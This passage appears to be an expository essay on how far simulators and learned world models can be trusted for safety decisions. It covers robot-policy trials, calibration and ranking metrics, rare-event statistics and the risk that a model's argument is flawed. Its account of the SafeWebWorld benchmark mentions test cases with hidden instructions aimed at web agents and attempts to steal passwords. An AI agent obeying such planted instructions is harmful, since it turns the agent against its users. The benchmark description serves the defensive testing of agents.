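$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\ \sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

It equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and is near 0 when there is no linear relationship.

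The mean maximum rank violation measures how badly a simulator misorders the options. For each option, one finds all the others that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, and takes the largest real difference among them. The measure is the average of these differences over all $n$ options:

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{j}\ |y_i-y_j|\cdot \mathbf 1\big[(x_i<x_j)\neq(y_i<y_j)\big]$$

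The last factor is 1 if the predicted and real orders disagree and 0 if they agree. A score of 0 is perfect, and swapping two options whose real outcomes are nearly equal raises the score only slightly.

Suppose a simulator predicts success rates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for three robot policies whose real rates are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Every prediction is 0.3 too low, but the correlation is 1 because both sets of rates rise in steps of 0.2, and the rank violation is 0 because the policies are in the right order. If the simulator had instead predicted 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, the correlation would fall to 0.5 and the rank violation would rise to about 0.13.

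The error of 0.3 doesn't matter to an engineer who only wants the best of the three policies, but one who requires a success rate of at least 80% would wrongly reject the best policy, because its predicted rate is 60% and its real rate is 90%. Errors of this kind can be dangerous when the simulator predicts rates of harm. If it predicted rupture rates of 1, 2 and 3 in 10,000 for three valve speeds, and the real rates were 1, 2 and 3 in 100, both measures would again be perfect. The operator would correctly choose the safest speed, but the pipe might still burst within weeks because the real risk at that speed is 100 times the predicted one.

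Calibration and outcome preservation can also come apart. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of methods for judging robot behaviour, define outcome preservation as a generated rollout ending in the same success or failure that the real run would have reached. But suppose a real gripper lifts a cup in 70% of attempts, and a simulator that includes chance has exactly the same rate. If chance works independently in the two runs, they agree in only

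$$0.7^2+0.3^2=58\%$$

of pairs, although the simulator is perfectly calibrated. One mismatch is therefore weak evidence of model error, and engineers need repeated trials to measure it.

Wan and colleagues add that when there is no real run, a person has to judge from the video alone what would have happened. That judgment may be useful, but it relies on the person's own world model, and the trial no longer pairs a simulated outcome with a real one.

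### Google DeepMind's trials with a video simulator

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) compares a learned simulator with more than 1,600 real trials at Google DeepMind. The simulator is Veo 2, a model that generates video from text, trained further on robot recordings. Given images of a starting scene and a sequence of arm positions, it generates what the robot's four cameras would show. A policy uses the generated images to choose its next movements, and this cycle continues for eight seconds. People watched each video and marked it as a success or a failure.

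The simulated and real trials in each pair had the same starting scene, instruction and policy, but the movements could differ. If the simulator draws a cup slightly out of place, the policy may reach for it differently than it would in reality. The trials therefore test predictions of how well a policy will perform, which is what its developers usually want to know, rather than predictions of what a fixed series of movements will do.

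The first comparison covered eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot. Their five tasks included putting grapes into one compartment of a box. The researchers used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, some with the instruction reworded, misspelt or translated. The simulator ranked the eight policies accurately. Its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones but had a strong linear correlation with them.

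The simulator also made visible mistakes, especially when the gripper touched small objects. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Such mistakes could explain why the simulator predicted too few successes, though the researchers didn't measure how much each kind contributed.

A second comparison tested whether the simulator could predict the effects of scenes outside the policies' training. The researchers edited images of ordinary scenes by changing the background with a coloured cloth or by adding a small soft toy, a large one, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. They ran five of the eight policy versions in the simulator from the edited images, then rebuilt the scenes as closely as they could with real objects and ran the policies there.

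For the policy that had done best in ordinary scenes, the simulator predicted that soft toys would affect its success least, a changed background more, and an unfamiliar object most. The real trials broadly matched these predictions. Across the changes of scene, the correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86 and the rank violation was 0.06. Predicted success was again lower than real success.

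A rank violation above zero means the simulator swapped or tied at least one pair of conditions. If it swapped only one pair among the four conditions, their real success rates differed by 0.12, so the mistake was fairly small. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers only four conditions. If predicted and real rates were unrelated and normally distributed, four points would still have a correlation of 0.86 or more about 7% of the time. The agreement across several policies and several kinds of change is better evidence than this one correlation.

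The simulation predicted differences between policies best when the background changed or toys were added. With unfamiliar objects, all five policies did badly, so there was little difference to predict. The videos still helped explain why they failed. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the best policy often went for a familiar banana instead. A developer who sees this in simulation knows what to look for on the real robot, even if the predicted failure rate is wrong.

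### Testing only the predicted dangers

The same researchers used the simulator to search for unsafe behaviour. They generated requests paired with images of a table, and had a language model keep only cases where the scene contained a hazard and neither the request nor the image alone showed what was safe. Each case also needed either a person within the robot's reach or some uncertainty about which object to take, where to put it or how to handle it.

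Choromanski and colleagues used real props to recreate two scenes in which the simulator had predicted unsafe behavior, and the real robot behaved unsafely in both. In one, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a human hand. In the other, it closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen.

The researchers chose these scenes because the simulator had predicted unsafe behaviour in them. They don't report how many scenes they simulated, how many predicted dangers they tried to reproduce, how many times they ran each one, or whether they tested any scenes in which the simulator predicted safe behaviour. The two successes show that the simulator can find real problems, which is valuable to a developer who would otherwise have missed them, but not how often its warnings are right or how many dangers it misses.

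Suppose a policy would behave unsafely in 50 of 1,000 scenes, and a simulator gives a warning for 20 of those and for no others. Real tests would confirm every warning, but the simulator would have missed 60% of the unsafe scenes. To discover the misses, the developers would have to test some of the 980 scenes without warnings, and they would need to test many if unsafe behaviour is rare among them.

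Anyone who simply assumed that the policy ignored hazards would also have predicted the two reported results, in which it reached for the block despite the hand and closed the laptop on the scissors. A stronger test would include scenes where the policy behaves safely for a reason that isn't obvious, to see whether the simulator predicts that too.

### A simulator as the reference, and a handful of real runs

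Real trials are slow, and it is hard to put every object back exactly where it was. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by using another simulator as the reference. They took 60 starting situations from RoboTwin 2.0, a physics simulator, and ran four policies on each, 240 runs in total. The tasks were hitting a block with a hammer, passing a block from one arm to the other, and placing a pair of shoes. They then gave their learned world model the starting images and the full sequence of movements from each run. Judges decided whether each video showed a success, without knowing which world model had made it.

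| | Succeeded in RoboTwin | Failed in RoboTwin |
|---|---|---|
| DreamTrue predicted success | 85 | 12 |
| DreamTrue predicted failure | 11 | 132 |

Because the pairs share their movements as well as their starting points, this is a direct test of outcome preservation, and the world model passed it in 217 of 240 runs. Its predicted success was good evidence of success in RoboTwin. The likelihood ratio was

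$$\frac{85/96}{12/144}\approx 10.6$$

which would raise even odds to about 91%. For an earlier world model called Ctrl-World, which wrongly predicted success in 26 runs, the ratio was about 4.8.

The table also shows how an average can hide errors. DreamTrue predicted 97 successes and there were 96, so its overall success rate was wrong by only 0.4 percentage points. But 23 individual predictions were wrong, and the 12 false successes almost cancelled the 11 false failures. Li and colleagues also compared success rates for each combination of policy, task and visual setting, with 10 runs in each group. Across the 24 groups, the average error was 7.08 percentage points and the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.964.

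These results show that the learned model can reproduce much of what RoboTwin does, but not that either one matches a real robot. If RoboTwin gives shoes too much friction and the learned model does too, the two will agree and both will be wrong. This could happen because the learned model was trained partly on other recordings from RoboTwin. Supplying all the movements in advance also makes the test easier in one respect, since a wrong image can't lead the policy to make a different movement.

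Li and colleagues also tested their model on 160 altered movements for a real type of robot, but didn't carry them out. Three judges looked for physical mistakes in each video, such as an object rising after the gripper had missed it. With extra training, the share of videos with mistakes in how the robot and objects interacted fell from 48% to 6%. That makes the videos more believable, but a video without such mistakes could still show the gripper dropping a cup that the real gripper would have held.

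In *Persistent Robot World Models*, Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues (2026) used a real robot but far fewer trials. They trained a world model on its own rollouts so that its predictions would degrade more slowly. To check the model's policy evaluations, they tested three policies on three tasks: putting a banana in a box, putting a block in a bowl, and rotating a marker. They ran each policy 5 times on the real robot and 11 times in simulation per task. A run earned partial credit for each stage it completed, such as reaching the banana or lifting it.

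The correlation between simulated and real progress was 0.822, compared with 0.796 for Ctrl-World. The rank violation was 0.006, compared with 0.053 for Ctrl-World. Both world models made the tasks look easier than they were.

Five runs are too few to rank policies reliably. If two policies have true success rates of 80% and 60%, and each is run five times, the better one will have more successes only about 64% of the time. The real-world ranking could therefore be partly luck, and could disagree with a simulator that ranks the policies correctly or agree with one that doesn't. If the nine combinations of task and policy are treated as independent points, a standard 95% interval for the correlation of 0.822 runs from about 0.35 to 0.96. The trials are fair evidence that the simulated and real results are related, but not that the new model's correlation is really higher than Ctrl-World's.

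| | Reference outcome | Number of reference runs | What each comparison shares | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | Real robot | Over 1,600 | Starting scene, instruction and policy | Too little success |
| Li and colleagues | Physics simulator | 240 | Starting scene and all movements | About right |
| Bardhan and colleagues | Real robot | 45 | Starting conditions and policy | Too much progress |

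Of the two world models compared with real robots, one overestimated how well the robots would do and the other underestimated it. So although learned world models often overestimate, an engineer can't assume that a new one does and subtract a standard correction. She has to measure that model's error on the kind of task she is using it for.

### Plausible predictions that leave out the danger

A correct prediction can still be a poor basis for a safety decision. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a software agent about to install an update. The agent's world model predicts that the update will install successfully, which may be true. But the prediction leaves out that the update comes from an unverified source, which is the reason not to install it.

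Hu and colleagues built the SafeWebWorld benchmark to test for such omissions. In each case, a model receives a user's goal, a security policy, the content of a web page and a proposed action. The model has to predict the action's consequences, state the facts that matter for security, and decide whether to carry out the action, ask the user first, or block it. The cases include attempts to steal passwords, unauthorised payments and pages with hidden instructions for the agent.

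People judged 3,000 predictions from ten models on the same 300 cases and found 86.1% plausible. But on the 240 cases where the right decision was to ask or block, the models stated only 23% to 38% of the decisive facts, even though those facts were in the material they had received.

A model can also avoid dangerous actions without distinguishing them from safe or doubtful ones. On the full test of 3,000 cases, one model allowed an unsafe action less than 0.1% of the time and blocked 99.9% of the actions it should have blocked, but it never asked the user when asking was the right decision. Counting only unsafe actions would have missed this failure.

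Stating the right facts didn't guarantee the right decision. A version of the Llama model with extra security training stated 88% of the decisive facts, compared with 23% for the original. But it correctly chose to ask in less than 1% of such cases, compared with 74% for the original. Most of that decline happened before the final stage of the extra training, so learning to state the facts may not have caused it. The result still shows that stating the facts and making the right decision need separate tests.

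Hu and colleagues constructed SafeWebWorld's reference outcomes without running any action on a live website, so the benchmark contains no paired trials. The 86.1% figure therefore measures how believable people found the predictions, not how often they came true. The benchmark tests what a prediction omits better than it tests whether the prediction is accurate.

A paired trial can reveal what a simulator omits if the people running it first list the facts their decision depends on. Suppose the plant's simulator calculates only the pressure in the pipe, and its results match the gauge in every trial. During each real opening, however, a relief valve sprays hot liquid over a walkway. An operator who compared only pressures would not count this as a wrong prediction, because the simulator made no prediction about the walkway. If she had first listed where the liquid goes as a fact she needed,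 she would have found that the simulator doesn't calculate it.

### From tried actions to untried ones

Paired trials cover only actions that someone has taken. To apply the results to an untried action, the operator has to assume that it resembles the tried ones in whatever determines the simulator's accuracy. This assumption is easy to accept for another half-speed opening under similar conditions, but whether it holds for a full-speed opening is in dispute.

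Suppose the simulator predicts correctly whether the pressure will stay below a safe limit in 96% of paired trials at half speed. The operator thinks there is a 60% chance that full speed is similar enough for this accuracy to carry over. If it isn't, she would trust the prediction no more than a coin toss. Her probability that the prediction for full speed is right should then be

$$0.6\times 0.96+0.4\times 0.5\approx 0.78$$

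She could run 5,000 more trials at half speed and learn the 96% figure very precisely, but her estimate would stay at about 78% if the accuracy didn't change. The estimate would rise if she had a better reason to think the two speeds are alike, such as a measurement showing that the pipe is too short for a pressure wave.

The way people choose actions for paired trials is a reason to doubt that the results extend to untried actions. The operator tests at half speed because she thinks it is safe and full speed may not be, so the tried and untried actions differ in the respect she cares about most. Choromanski and colleagues likewise rebuilt scenes with cloths and soft toys, and they acknowledge that a limited number of safety tests with real props can't fully represent the situations a robot may meet.

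Their trials with edited scenes, however, also tested the step from familiar to unfamiliar scenes, because they predicted the effect of a change before making it. If a simulator passes many such tests with different kinds of change, there is some reason to trust it with the next kind. But this support is weaker than the number of trials suggests, because a thousand runs that cover four kinds of change provide only four examples of how well predictions carry over to a new kind. Gao and colleagues also note that a task, its surroundings and the robot's body can all change together, which makes it harder to tell what has to be adapted.

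In their review, Xu and colleagues call a result demonstrated only if an experiment measured a physical outcome and the limits within which the result holds are stated. They apply the label to that result, not to the whole system that produced it. This rule is useful for reporting simulator tests. Under it, the operator could say that paired trials support the simulator's predicted pressures for cold liquid at up to half speed, but not that the simulator as a whole is validated.

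### Whether a model can be verified

In a 1994 article in *Science*, Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system, meaning show that it is true. Verification is possible in a closed system such as arithmetic, where everything relevant is part of the system, but natural systems are open. A groundwater model, for instance, relies on geologists' estimates of the properties of the rock between boreholes, and it may leave out an unknown process.

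A successful prediction doesn't remove this uncertainty. Inferring that a model is true because its prediction was correct is a logical fallacy, since a false model may predict the same result. For example, two errors can cancel each other. Suppose the plant's simulator starts from a pressure 2 bar too high and predicts only half the rise that opening the valve causes. A slow opening raises the pressure by 4 bar, and the simulator predicts the peak exactly, so a hundred paired trials with slow openings would reveal neither error. A fast opening raises the pressure by 12 bar, and the predicted peak is 4 bar too low.

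Oreskes and her colleagues accepted that a match with observations can confirm a model, meaning support it to some degree. They objected to calling a model "verified" or "validated" on that basis, because decision-makers may conclude that its predictions are reliable. In their view, models are most useful for guiding further study, for example by showing which measurements matter most.

Many engineers say they don't need a model to be true. A 1998 guide from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics defines validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world for its intended uses. It defines verification separately, as checking that the program correctly implements the model its developers described. V&V 40, a 2018 standard for medical devices from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, requires a manufacturer to first state what question the model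 will help to answer and what part it will play. How much evidence the model then needs depends on how heavily the decision relies on it and how much harm a wrong decision could do.

A simulator can provide evidence even if nobody has proved that its model is completely true. Crash simulations and weather forecasts are useful without such proof, and the argument from open systems would count equally against most scientific theories. If evidence is defined as something that changes a probability, it doesn't require certainty. When a simulator's prediction could easily have failed and didn't, the operator has some reason to trust the simulator more.

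But judging a model for a stated use doesn't solve the problem of untried actions. If the stated use is to predict fast openings, and every trial was at half speed or below, someone still has to argue that the trials are relevant. V&V 40 calls for an assessment of that relevance, which the trials alone can't provide. In the example of the cancelling errors, the simulator's record at low speed is perfect, and people would find the problem only by examining its starting pressure and its predicted rise.

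Given the same paired trials, the operator could reasonably trust the simulator for one purpose but not another. She might let it choose which half-speed schedule to try next, since a bad choice would lose an hour's production and she would soon see the error on the gauge. She would need much stronger evidence before opening the valve fast with people nearby, because the first sign of an error might be a burst pipe.

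## Predicting hazards too rare to be observed often

Instead of relying on the simulator, the operator could clear everyone away from the pipe and repeatedly open the real valve fast. If nothing bursts, the record will eventually support a claim about how safe fast openings are, but for a rare hazard this can take years.

### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the real chance of a rupture on one fast opening, and suppose the openings are independent and all alike. The chance that $n$ of them pass without a rupture is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually look for the largest $p$ at which such a clean record would still occur 5% of the time:

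$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. The result, called the rule of three, is that the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$ after $n$ trials without a failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, from keyhole operations. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out a death rate above 3%, but not one of 2%.

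To claim a rupture rate below 1 in 10,000, the operator needs about 30,000 openings without a rupture, which would take more than eight years at ten a day. If one opening bursts the pipe, she needs about 47,000 in total. Her log has 400 slow openings, none of which ended in a rupture. That is only enough to claim a rupture rate below 0.75%, and only for slow openings.

The 95% means that if the rate were higher than $3/n$, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time, not that the rate has a 95% probability of being below $3/n$. To get a probability for the rate itself, the operator needs a prior opinion about it. If she treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand, the 95% limit is again about $3/n$. The Jeffreys prior, another standard "neutral" choice, gives about $1.9/n$, so after 30,000 clean openings her limit would be 1 in 16,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. Winkler,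 Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, take such conflicts as a reason to use any real knowledge available, such as records of similar pipes.

They also warn that a deliberately cautious limit can backfire in later decisions. For example, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators tell companies to use the rule of three for some side effects that doctors report only after a drug goes on sale. If none of the 1,000 people who took the drug in trials had the side effect, the limit is 3 in 1,000, even if the true rate is one in a million. A patient who mistakes that limit for the actual rate may refuse a drug she needs.

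### How far a car must drive

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

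That is the best case, because real cars will sometimes kill people. Suppose a company wants to estimate the death rate to within 20%. The relative error of a count depends on how many events it contains, and the company would need to observe about

$$\left(\frac{1.96}{0.20}\right)^2\approx 96$$

deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the same fleet. The safer the cars are, the longer it takes to measure how safe they are. By comparison, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015. Companies have larger fleets now, but they also change the software, and the miles driven by an old version count towards the safety of a new one only if the change didn't affect how the car fails.

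More common events require much less test-driving. Police and insurers receive reports of about 190 crashes per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, a company needs only about 1.6 million crash-free miles to show that its cars crash no more often than that. But a company whose cars do crash during testing has to drive them much further. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about either deaths or injuries, so developers need other methods as well.

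### Making rare events common in simulation

A computer can simulate 30,000 fast openings overnight without anyone getting hurt. But Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, describe estimating a failure rate by counting simulated failures as inefficient and inaccurate when failures are rare. If the simulated rupture rate is $p$, the relative error after $n$ rollouts is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, so an error of 10% requires about 100 simulated ruptures. At a rate of one in a million, that takes about 100 million rollouts.

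Importance sampling avoids most of this waste. The engineer runs the simulator under conditions that make ruptures common, then gives each rupture a smaller weight to compensate. Let $x$ stand for the conditions of one rollout, $p(x)$ for their probability in normal operation and $q(x)$ for the probability with which she chooses them. Let $\mathbf 1_F(x)$ be 1 if the rollout ends in a rupture and 0 if it doesn't. Then

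$$P(F)=\sum_x p(x)\,\mathbf 1_F(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\mathbf 1_F(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

She can therefore draw $n$ sets of conditions from $q$ and average the weighted ruptures:

$$\hat P=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1_F(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Take model A, the simulator without a pressure wave, which gave 2 ruptures in 10,000 rollouts. Suppose every rupture in it begins with a surge in the supply. Surges occur in 1 of 2,500 openings and burst the pipe half the time, so the model's rupture rate is 1 in 5,000. The engineer now reruns it with a surge in half of the rollouts:

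1. Of 10,000 rollouts, about 5,000 have a surge and about 2,500 end in a rupture.
2. A surge has a probability of 0.0004 in normal operation and 0.5 in her runs, so each rupture gets a weight of 0.0004/0.5, or 0.0008.
3. The weighted ruptures add up to 2,500 × 0.0008 = 2, and 2 in 10,000 is the correct rate of 0.02%.

Using reweighted rollouts instead of ordinary ones reduces the relative error of this estimate from about 70% to under 2%. Plain counting would need about 17 million rollouts to reach the same precision.

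The estimate will miss some ruptures if the engineer overlooks a way for the pipe to burst, such as a stuck relief valve, and never includes it in her chosen conditions. If she includes it only rarely, most batches will give an estimate that is too low, and an occasional batch will give one that is far too high because it contains a single rupture with an enormous weight. She also has to supply $p(x)$. If she assumes that surges occur once in 2,500 openings when they really occur once in 250, the estimate will be ten times too low, however small its sampling error.

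Often nobody knows in advance which conditions to favour. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes methods that identify them from successive batches of rollouts. In the cross-entropy method, the engineer runs a batch, ranks the rollouts by how close each came to a rupture, and selects the worst, typically 1% to 20% of the batch. She then shifts $q$ towards the conditions that produced them and runs another batch. After several rounds, ruptures are common enough to count, and the weights correct for the changes to $q$.

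Multilevel splitting instead breaks one rare event into several less rare ones. Suppose 1 in 10 rollouts of model A has a peak above 16 bar, 1 in 10 of those goes above 20, 1 in 10 of those goes above 24, and 1 in 5 of those bursts the pipe. Then

$$P(F)=\tfrac1{10}\times\tfrac1{10}\times\tfrac1{10}\times\tfrac15=\tfrac1{5000}$$

The engineer estimates each factor by generating new rollouts from the ones that passed the previous level. A few thousand rollouts in total may be enough, because no single factor is small.

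### Searching for a failure

An engineer may want only an example of a failure, not its probability. Corso and colleagues call this task falsification and distinguish it from finding the most likely failure. For a system that steers aircraft away from each other, engineers might define failure as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. A search program varies conditions such as the other pilot's manoeuvres, records how close the aircraft came, and tries variations on whatever brought them closest. It can find a failure in a few hundred simulated runs, even when millions of random runs might not produce one.

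The number of runs a search needs to find a failure does not indicate how often that failure would happen. Suppose a search of a valve simulator finds a rupture on its 40th run, in a case that combines a surge, hot liquid and a stuck relief valve. If these occur independently in 1 of 2,500, 1 of 4 and 1 of 10,000 openings, the combination arises once in 100 million openings. The search found it quickly because it selects conditions likely to cause a failure, and it would have been equally quick if the combination arose once a week.

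The engineer could report 1 in 100 million for that combination, but not for ruptures in general, because other combinations may also cause them. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), searches tend to find only one failure, such as the most likely or the most severe. Shi and colleagues don't use their search results to estimate how often world models fail, because a legal starting position may hardly ever occur in use.

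Search and importance sampling work well together. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the certification company DNV, describes a procedure in which engineers find the region where failures are likely, concentrate their test runs there, and use the reweighted results to certify a limit on the failure probability.

All of these methods produce facts about the simulator. A rupture found by search may result from a programming error, and the real pipe may burst in some way the simulator leaves out. Still, engineers can use a simulated failure to decide which real conditions to examine. If the search finds no failures, they learn much less, unless they know how thoroughly it covered the possibilities.

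### When the calculation may be wrong

Suppose the engineers do all this perfectly and report that model A bursts the pipe in 0.02% of fast openings. The operator still can't adopt 0.02% as her own estimate, because A may be the wrong model. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make this point about every calculation of a small risk. Let $f$ be the chance that the argument behind the calculation has a serious flaw, $r_s$ the risk of disaster if the argument is sound, and $r_f$ the risk if it is flawed. Then

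$$\text{overall risk}=(1-f)\,r_s+f\,r_f$$

An expert's report gives only $r_s$. For the valve, with the odds of 9 to 1 between models A and B and B's rupture rate of 5%, the operator's risk is

$$0.9\times0.02\%+0.1\times5\%\approx0.52\%$$

This is about 26 times the simulator's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the case in which the simulator is wrong.

The possibility of a flawed argument matters more when the calculated risk is smaller. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is seriously flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that the catastrophe would happen if it is. She should then estimate the risk at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the report had put the risk at 10%, the same doubts would hardly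 have changed that figure.

One chance in a thousand of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Hospital staff get a dose wrong in perhaps 1% to 2% of cases, even though lives depend on the calculation. A prediction can also be wrong because the model behind it is wrong, even if the arithmetic is correct. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the underlying theory and knew that the stakes were high, but they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model neglected lithium-7's contribution to the explosion.

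Physicists met this problem when they assessed whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth. An influential 1999 analysis put the risk from a collider at Brookhaven in New York at less than 2 in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but people would find themselves on a surviving planet even if most planets perished. Their corrected estimate was lower still, below one in a trillion per year, but experts had relied on the argument for years without seeing the flaw.

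*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. With a figure that small, how worried anyone should be depends almost entirely on the chance that the reasoning behind it is mistaken, and on how likely a disaster would be in that case.

One could object that $r_f$ is usually a guess, and that it is better to keep the calculated figure, which at least has a derivation. The operator can take her 5% from model B, but someone who suspects a flaw usually doesn't know what it is, so she has no rival model from which to calculate the risk. Ord and colleagues agree that nobody has much idea what value to give $r_f$ for the collider.

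But anyone who uses 0.02% as the overall risk has made a guess too, namely that the pipe would be about as safe if the model were wrong. That is a hard guess to defend. And the operator can learn something without settling on a value. If she thinks the risk under a flawed model is somewhere between 1% and 20%, her overall risk is between about 0.12% and 2%, which is at least six times the simulator's figure wherever the truth lies. She can also work backwards. To get the overall risk below 0.1%, she would need a reason to think that the risk under a flawed model was below

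$$\frac{0.1\%-0.9\times0.02\%}{0.1}=0.82\%$$

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that rough numbers are unavoidable when someone has to choose, because doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers who worried about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either. This seems right about decisions, but the numbers are still guesses rather than measurements. An operator who reports 0.52% should say that the 10% and the 5% are judgments.

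Ord and colleagues respond to the objection that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They answer that when there is no plausible mechanism for disaster, dropping the pencil is no more likely to cause one than not dropping it, so the two possibilities cancel out. The risks of a fast and a slow valve don't cancel out, because a pressure wave could plausibly burst a pipe, and keeping the valve slow doesn't set one off.

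Doubt about an argument also shrinks if a second, independent argument reaches the same conclusion. A safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider gave three reasons why any black holes it made would be harmless. First, they would evaporate. Second, if they didn't, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and charged black holes produced in nature would already have done visible damage. Third, even stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or, having also been produced in nature, would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Each reason matters only if the ones before it fail. At the plant, a second simulator adds little if its engineers used the same equations and the same log. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Towards Safe World Models* about learned simulators that engineers use to evaluate other systems.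 Their evidence is worth more if the simulator is independent of the system being tested and its simulated conditions cover those the system will meet.

### Warnings that people heed

If a simulator warns of a rupture and the operator therefore keeps the valve slow, nobody finds out whether the warning was right. Suppose that over a year a safety system reviews 1,000 proposed actions at the plant. It blocks 50 and allows 950, one of which causes an accident:

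| | Accident | No accident | Outcome unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed (950) | 1 | 949 | 0 |
| Blocked (50) | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The accident shows that the simulation missed a hazard, but nobody can count its false alarms, because the 50 blocked actions were never carried out. Anywhere from none to all of them might have ended in accidents.

Even the share of dangerous actions that the system misses is unknown. If all 50 blocked actions would have caused accidents, it missed 1 of 51 dangerous actions, or 2%. If none would have, it missed the only dangerous action, or 100%. A manager could therefore conclude from the same records that the system works superbly or that it works badly.

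The engineers' warning about *Challenger* is famous because managers overruled it in 1986 and the shuttle broke apart. If the managers had postponed the launch, the engineers could not have proved they were right, and the managers might have remembered the delay as costly and unnecessary.

The missing outcomes can also make later predictions less accurate. If engineers retrain a world model on the year's records, it will learn from 949 successes and one failure, with no examples of the actions the safety system rated most dangerous. It is therefore likely to share the weakness of the robot models trained mostly on successes.

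A company can learn some of these outcomes by allowing a few blocked actions, chosen at random from those whose worst result would be tolerable. But a few trials give little evidence about the risk. If five actions go ahead without harm, the share of blocked actions that would have caused accidents could still be as high as 45%. Even if each action carried a 5% risk of an accident, enough to justify blocking it, there would be a 77% chance that all five caused none. For hazards that could kill someone, even this small experiment is unacceptable.

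### Substitutes for the missing outcomes

The usual response is to collect outcomes that resemble the rare ones, most naturally near misses. Ord and colleagues suggest checking a risk estimate against smaller, more common disasters if the same model also makes predictions about them. Suppose that in 10,000 real openings at moderate speed, the pressure exceeds 12 bar 1,000 times, 14 bar 100 times and 16 bar 10 times. Each extra 2 bar divides the frequency by ten, so if this pattern continues, the pressure should exceed 20 bar about once in 100,000 openings. If the simulator predicts the same three frequencies, the operator has some reason to trust its figure for 20 bar.

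This works only if near misses and accidents have the same causes. If ruptures come from a pressure wave and ordinary high pressures come from small surges, counting high pressures does little to predict ruptures. A car company could make the same mistake if it used minor crashes to predict fatal ones. A self-driving car might avoid nearly all minor crashes but fail to see a pedestrian in rare situations, so a larger share of its crashes would be fatal.

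A scaled-down trial can miss a hazard if the equipment is made smaller but the timing stays the same. Besides opening the real valve at half speed, which she has already considered, the operator could test a small copy of the pipe. Suppose a pressure wave travels through the liquid at 1,200 metres a second. It returns to the valve after 0.1 seconds in a 60-metre pipe, but after 0.01 seconds in a six-metre copy. If the valve takes 0.05 seconds to open, it is fully open before the wave returns in the real pipe. In the copy, the wave returns while the valve is still opening and can weaken the surge. To reproduce the danger, she would have to open the small valve ten times faster. An engineer who didn't suspect a wave wouldn't know to do this, and tests on the copy would not reveal the danger.

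Testing components separately can require far fewer trials than testing them together. Suppose an accident happens only if a pressure limiter and a relief valve both fail, and each fails once in 1,000 times. If they fail independently, both fail once in a million. Engineers would need about 3 million clean trials to show this by testing the parts together, but about 3,000 trials of each part would show that each fails less than once in 1,000. This reasoning works only if the failures are independent. If a power cut disables both parts once in 10,000 times, the real rate is about 100 times higher, and tests of the separate parts would not reveal it. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers can test air bags in parts because air bags are fairly simple and work in well-defined conditions. Self-driving cars are neither simple nor limited to well-defined conditions.

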